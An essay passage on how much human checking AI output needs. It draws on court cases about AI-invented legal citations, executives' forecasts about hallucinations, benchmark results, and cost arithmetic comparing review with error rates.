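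Legal citations fall between these cases. Lawyers owe the court their own judgement about the law, but a database can confirm whether a ruling exists. Suppose future tools put a material error in only one brief in 10,000. If a check cost $200 per brief and caught 80% of errors, lawyers would spend $2.5 million for each error caught. Courts might still insist on the check, but lawyers would have good reason to ask whether software could do most of it. The High Court of Justice required lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, but did not consider whether a program could make the comparison.

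### Staffing, records and training

A duty to check limits how much AI output an organisation can use. The team in the earlier example went from 200 outputs a week to 2,000. If a rule required a qualified person to check every output, the team would need 25 full-time reviewers. Without more reviewers, it could still release only 200 a week. Rules that accept testing on a sample, as Opinion 512 does for contract summaries, let an organisation use far more of the extra output.

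Someone must also decide who is responsible at each step. The law centre in the *Ayinde* case was an overstretched charity that relied on its barristers' expertise and had never checked their citations. When the council's lawyer wrote that five cases could not be found, the supervising solicitor approved a reply that dismissed the problem. The court referred him to his regulator and cleared the paralegal, who had passed on every message and followed instructions. After the hearing, the centre began to check all citations from barristers. The High Court also warned that in future cases it would ask whether a firm's leaders had taken practical measures to prevent such errors.

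Records matter because reviewers may later have to prove what they did. In the £89.4 million case, a barrister had seen the documents before the solicitor filed them, but the two sides disagreed about what he had advised, and nobody had kept a note. In California, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. That may be hard if its only record is a manager's click on "approve".

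A useful record would include the output, the evidence the reviewer consulted, any corrections and the time spent. It would also help the office estimate its error rate. The share of outputs that reviewers correct is roughly the error rate, p, multiplied by the chance of catching an error, d. If reviewers correct nothing in 5,000 outputs, either the model rarely makes errors or the reviewers are missing them. The office could find out which by planting a few known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

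Training is harder to protect. The trainee barrister said that nobody had checked any of her written work during the second half of her training year, although her chambers disputed her account of her supervision. The judges' comparison between AI and a trainee holds for responsibility, but it leaves out that a trainee learns from being corrected. A supervisor who explains why a case doesn't support an argument is also preparing the trainee to review the next trainee's work. If a firm has AI write the first draft and a partner review it, the junior misses both the practice in drafting and the correction.

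A firm could instead have juniors check AI drafts against the sources. They would read many judgments and learn to notice when a citation doesn't support a claim. But they would get less practice finding cases and choosing arguments, so they might not notice when the best argument was missing from a draft. They would still need to write some briefs from scratch and have an experienced lawyer check them, even if AI could produce the same briefs in minutes.

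## Predictions and the arguments behind them

A law firm deciding how to train its juniors today has to guess how much checking AI output will need when those juniors are partners. Leaders of AI companies have made relevant forecasts, and the deadlines for several of them have passed.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about hallucinations in New Delhi. According to O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* (2023), Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and said that by then "we won't still talk about these".

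Suleyman gave a date for his prediction but didn't say how to measure it. One fair test would be whether the best product at the end of 2025 gave at least 90% fewer wrong answers than the best one of mid-2023 to the same questions. He may have come close on short factual questions, since GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got about 95% of SimpleQA right. But he was wrong about harder questions. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of about 30% on HalluHard, which mostly counts claims that the cited source doesn't support. In *Agents of action*, a later forecast for 2025, Suleyman predicted only that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate", which almost any improvement would satisfy.

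The window Altman predicted ran from December 2024 to June 2025. Whether models were in a "much better place" by then depends on the test. OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, still had a hallucination rate of about 33% on questions about people. His prediction that nobody would be talking about hallucinations clearly failed, because OpenAI called them "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" in September 2025.

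Others set shorter deadlines. In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported this prediction by a former Google researcher. "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", because it requires only that someone find a method, not that companies use it. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, says that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman bet him in 2023 that hallucinations would disappear in three months. Marcus says he offered to stake $100,000 and Hoffman declined.

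The sceptics have a better record, partly because they made easier predictions. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, forecast that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI" in 2025, and they did. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. But "haunt" is as vague as "largely eliminated". The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". That claim has no deadline, and a single error in any future year would support it.

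### Do models hallucinate less than people?

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that existing models probably "hallucinate less than humans" but "in more surprising ways", though he said this "really depends how you measure it", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) limits the claim to "well-defined factual settings".

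Testing this claim would require deciding which people to compare with the models, what those people may look up, and how to score "I don't know". On SimpleQA, most people would say they don't know when an obscure politician was vice president, so they would get few questions right and few wrong. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 would probably get more questions right than they would, but also more wrong. If the people had an hour and a library, they might do better than the model on both measures.

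An office would learn more by comparing the model with the employee who would otherwise do the job, using the same files and weighting each error by the harm it could do. The few studies that come close to this comparison, mostly of doctors, have mixed results.

The "surprising ways" in which models err matter as much as the rate. A supervisor expects a tired junior to miscopy a date but not to invent a judge. Suppose a junior makes a material error in 2% of documents and the supervisor catches 80% of those errors. Suppose also that a model errs in 1% of documents, but the supervisor catches only 30% of those errors because they look in the wrong places. Errors then remain in 0.4% of the junior's documents and 0.7% of the model's. Even if Amodei is right about the rate, the office could send out more errors by using the model.

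### Huang's claim that hallucinations have stopped

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC in February 2026 that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating," according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. Fifteen months earlier, he had thought a solution was several years away and would take more computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*.

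Huang's 2026 claim is false if taken literally, because a single invented reference refutes it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* cites HalluHard's results against it. But HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, so its hallucination rates don't refute a weaker claim about everyday use. Huang may have meant only that people now rarely notice hallucinations because they have become so rare. Whether people notice them depends on the readers as well as the models, since readers can miss errors. Most of the doctors who sent faulty AI drafts to patients hadn't noticed much wrong with them. A testable claim would specify a product, a kind of work and the largest share of outputs that may contain a material error.

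Huang was defending his customers' spending in the same interview. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) reports that he argued that about $660 billion of planned data centre investment was sustainable, and warns that Nvidia always has to sound positive about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) quotes a milder remark from the interview, that AI "has become useful and very capable", which investors could accept without believing anything about hallucinations.

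### Surveys, expert panels and betting markets

Surveys include people with less financial interest in AI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that drew on a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. On the question about factuality, about 60% doubted that factuality or trustworthiness problems would soon be solved.

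That question combined two problems and left each respondent to decide what "soon" and "solved" meant. Someone who expected models to make one error in 10,000 answers by 2030 could reasonably have answered either way. The respondents had also chosen to take part, so they may not represent the field, and they answered before the sharp drop in Google's models' wrong answers to short questions. The survey is good evidence that researchers in early 2025 didn't share the confidence company leaders had shown in 2023, but it is weak evidence about how reliable models will be in 2030.

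The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, concludes that current techniques can lower failure rates but not far enough for many high-stakes uses. The report assesses the models of early 2026 and is not a forecast, but it does treat the reliability a model needs as dependent on the stakes, as the break-even rate does.

People who bet on a forecast have a reason to be accurate, though a weak one if the money isn't real. In November 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave an 8% chance that hallucinations would be "a fixed problem" by the end of that year. The creator of the question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, was to decide what counted as fixed. In March 2026, traders in a much smaller Manifold market, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions*, gave at least even odds to Marcus's prediction that "pure"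 language models will still hallucinate in 2029. A product that searches the web and checks its own citations may not count as "pure", so it could become very reliable without affecting the bet.

### How much weight to give expert opinion

Nearly everyone quoted so far has an interest in the answer. Nvidia sells chips, OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and Marcus's reputation rests partly on his criticism of language models. Their claims may still be true, but remarks that run against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Altman joked to an audience in New Delhi that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". That same summer, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said there would always be "some rate" of error in systems that predict the next word, though neither she nor Altman said what that rate would be.

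Some of the disagreement is about L, the loss from an uncaught error, rather than how often models err. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, whose customers write marketing pitches, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave people new ideas. Marcus was thinking of white-collar jobs in which, as he told The Star, "getting the right answer actually matters", so he and Orlick could both be right about the same model.

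A useful forecast would specify the work and the threshold. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2028, lawyers who check 2,000 randomly chosen contract summaries from a leading product will find a material error in fewer than 10 of them. This threshold, 0.5%, is the break-even rate for the earlier $5,000 task. Anyone could test the forecast by reading the summaries, although this would cost $40,000 at $20 each. None of the forecasts above is nearly this specific. The reasons people give for them are more informative and fall into two opposing arguments.

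### The argument that verification will stay

1. Models' errors will never fall to zero.
2. The errors that remain will be harder for people to spot.
3. As models improve, people will use them for harder and costlier tasks.
4. No automated checker will catch every kind of error that matters.
5. People will therefore have to go on checking AI output.

Xu and colleagues used computability theory to argue that hallucinations can't be eliminated entirely. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's language models, reached the same conclusion from experience, saying on a podcast that IBM quotes, "There are always going to be hallucinations." The claim is almost certainly true, but it does very little to show that human verification will remain necessary, because an error rate can stay above zero forever and still fall below break-even, as the theorem from Suzuki and colleagues allows.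 Suppose an office's error rate is 2% and halves every year. It reaches the 0.5% break-even rate of the $5,000 task in two years and the 0.025% rate of the $100,000 task in a little over six. A rate that levels off above break-even would support the argument for continued verification. To find out whether that happens, an office would have to audit the same kind of work, by the same standard, with each new generation of models.

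The claim about hidden errors comes from Bender, who told O'Brien that even if developers make models right more often, the remaining failures will probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. HalluHard provides some support, since web search removed more of the invented sources than of the unsupported claims about real sources. Researchers could test the claim directly by placing real errors from an old model and a new one in similar documents and counting how many from each model reviewers catch.

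If Bender is right, though, people may check outputs less. Suppose an error in a task costs $5,000 and the model errs in 1% of outputs. A $20 check that catches 80% of errors prevents $40 of expected loss. If the remaining errors are so hard to spot that the same check catches only 20%, it prevents $10 and is no longer worth paying for, although the output is no safer. For the argument to hold, better checks must also exist at a price people will pay. Opening every cited source is one such check, if it doesn't take too long.

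Catalini and colleagues expect AI to move from chat and short pieces of code to longer and riskier work, and it has begun to. In 2023, people worried about chatbots' answers. By December 2025, Suleyman, who had moved to Microsoft, was describing software that could click through websites and buy a gift. "It doesn't always get it right," he told Bloomberg (2025). A firm could use its records to check whether harder work cancels out the gains from better models. It does at that firm if the error rate falls from year to year on a fixed set of old tasks but not across everything the firm now gives to AI.

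But using AI for new tasks doesn't bring back the checks on old ones. A firm that starts using AI for merger agreements may need more reviewers in total, but it can still stop reading every meeting summary. It can also keep AI away from the hardest work if checking the output would take as long as doing the work. The spread of AI to new work therefore supports a prediction about the total amount of checking, but not about whether any particular output will need it.

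The claim about automated checkers has the most support in current practice, because software still misses many important omissions, poor judgements and facts that nobody recorded. Developers could refute it for one kind of work at a time by having experts audit a large random sample of the outputs that the software passed. But software can make human review not worth its cost without catching every kind of error, which human reviewers don't do either. In the earlier example, a person's check on the $5,000 task was a waste of money when software caught only half of the errors. The premise would be stronger as a claim that automated checkers will leave an error rate above break-even and that people can catch enough of the remaining errors.

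### The argument that verification will fade

1. Models will learn to abstain when they are unsure and to consult sources when they can.
2. Automated checkers will catch most of the errors that remain.
3. The error rate will then fall below that of professionals who do the same work.
4. A person who reviews such work will add little.
5. Human verification will therefore fade.

Someone could accept most of both arguments. Soule, for example, expects hallucinations to continue but wants software "verification layers" to detect statements that lack evidence. Her view supports the first step of one argument and the second step of the other.

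OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, and that recognizing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can respond to a question in Māori by saying it doesn't know the language. A model that has learned some Māori has the harder task of judging whether it has learned enough to answer. Leading models usually have this kind of partial knowledge, and HalluHard found that they guess more about obscure works than about invented ones.

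Customers may also dislike a model that abstains. At a conference in 2023, Altman called it "naive" to make models say only what they are completely sure of, because the result "won't have the magic that people like so much" (ITPro, *OpenAI's Sam Altman*). He was objecting to a threshold of 100%, and a product could use 75% for a casual question and 99% for a drug dose. But developers still have to choose how readily a model abstains, and their choices have differed. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gave few wrong answers but left half the questions without a full answer, while Claude Fable 5.1 guessed far more often. The premise will look stronger if the most widely used products come to give as few wrong answers as Argon while fully answering more questions, and weaker if customers abandon cautious models for ones that always answer.

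The case for automated checkers depends on measurements of how many real errors they catch in outputs that experts have also examined. The main doubt is whether checkers fail independently of the models they check. Three leading automated judges shared so many errors that their majority vote was barely better than a single judge. Soule's layers would compare a model's statements with the material it was given. This could catch much of the output that the material doesn't support, but it would miss errors in the material itself. The assumption of independence is safest where the checker can use a different kind of evidence, such as a registry or a proof.

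Amodei is the best-known advocate of the claim that models err less than people. A convincing test would give real files to both, hide from the graders whether a person or a model did the work, and measure harm as well as errors. Even if the model clearly won, it could still repeat the same error everywhere it is used, which an average error rate wouldn't show. When 500 doctors occasionally misread an abbreviation, their mistakes affect different patients and drugs, but 500 clinics using a model that always misreads the same abbreviation will all make the same mistake until someone discovers it. The average loss per error might be the same, but an insurer would worry more about the shared mistake. Having people check a small sample of notes across clinics could catch such a fault early, even when checking every note isn't worthwhile.

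Human review would still be needed if models stopped hallucinating, because a model that never states a falsehood can still leave out a patient's transplant assessment, and some laws require a person to be involved whatever the error rate. Yet it seems obvious to people on both sides that reliable models would need little review. The Decoder rejects Huang's claim but goes too far in agreeing that if hallucinations were solved, the "human in the loop" would be mostly unnecessary, even for legal advice and medical diagnoses.

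A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still reduce the number of errors, depending on how many correct outputs the reviewer spoils. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer who would get 50 wrong working alone corrects 8 of the model's 20 errors. If the reviewer also spoils one in a thousand of the correct outputs, about 13 errors remain. If the reviewer spoils one in a hundred, about 22 remain, which is more than the model made. Researchers could measure the effect of review by sending a random half of a model's outputs to reviewers and comparing the final errors in the two halves. In most existing trials, researchers plant far more errors than a good model makes, so reviewers see few correct outputs they could spoil.
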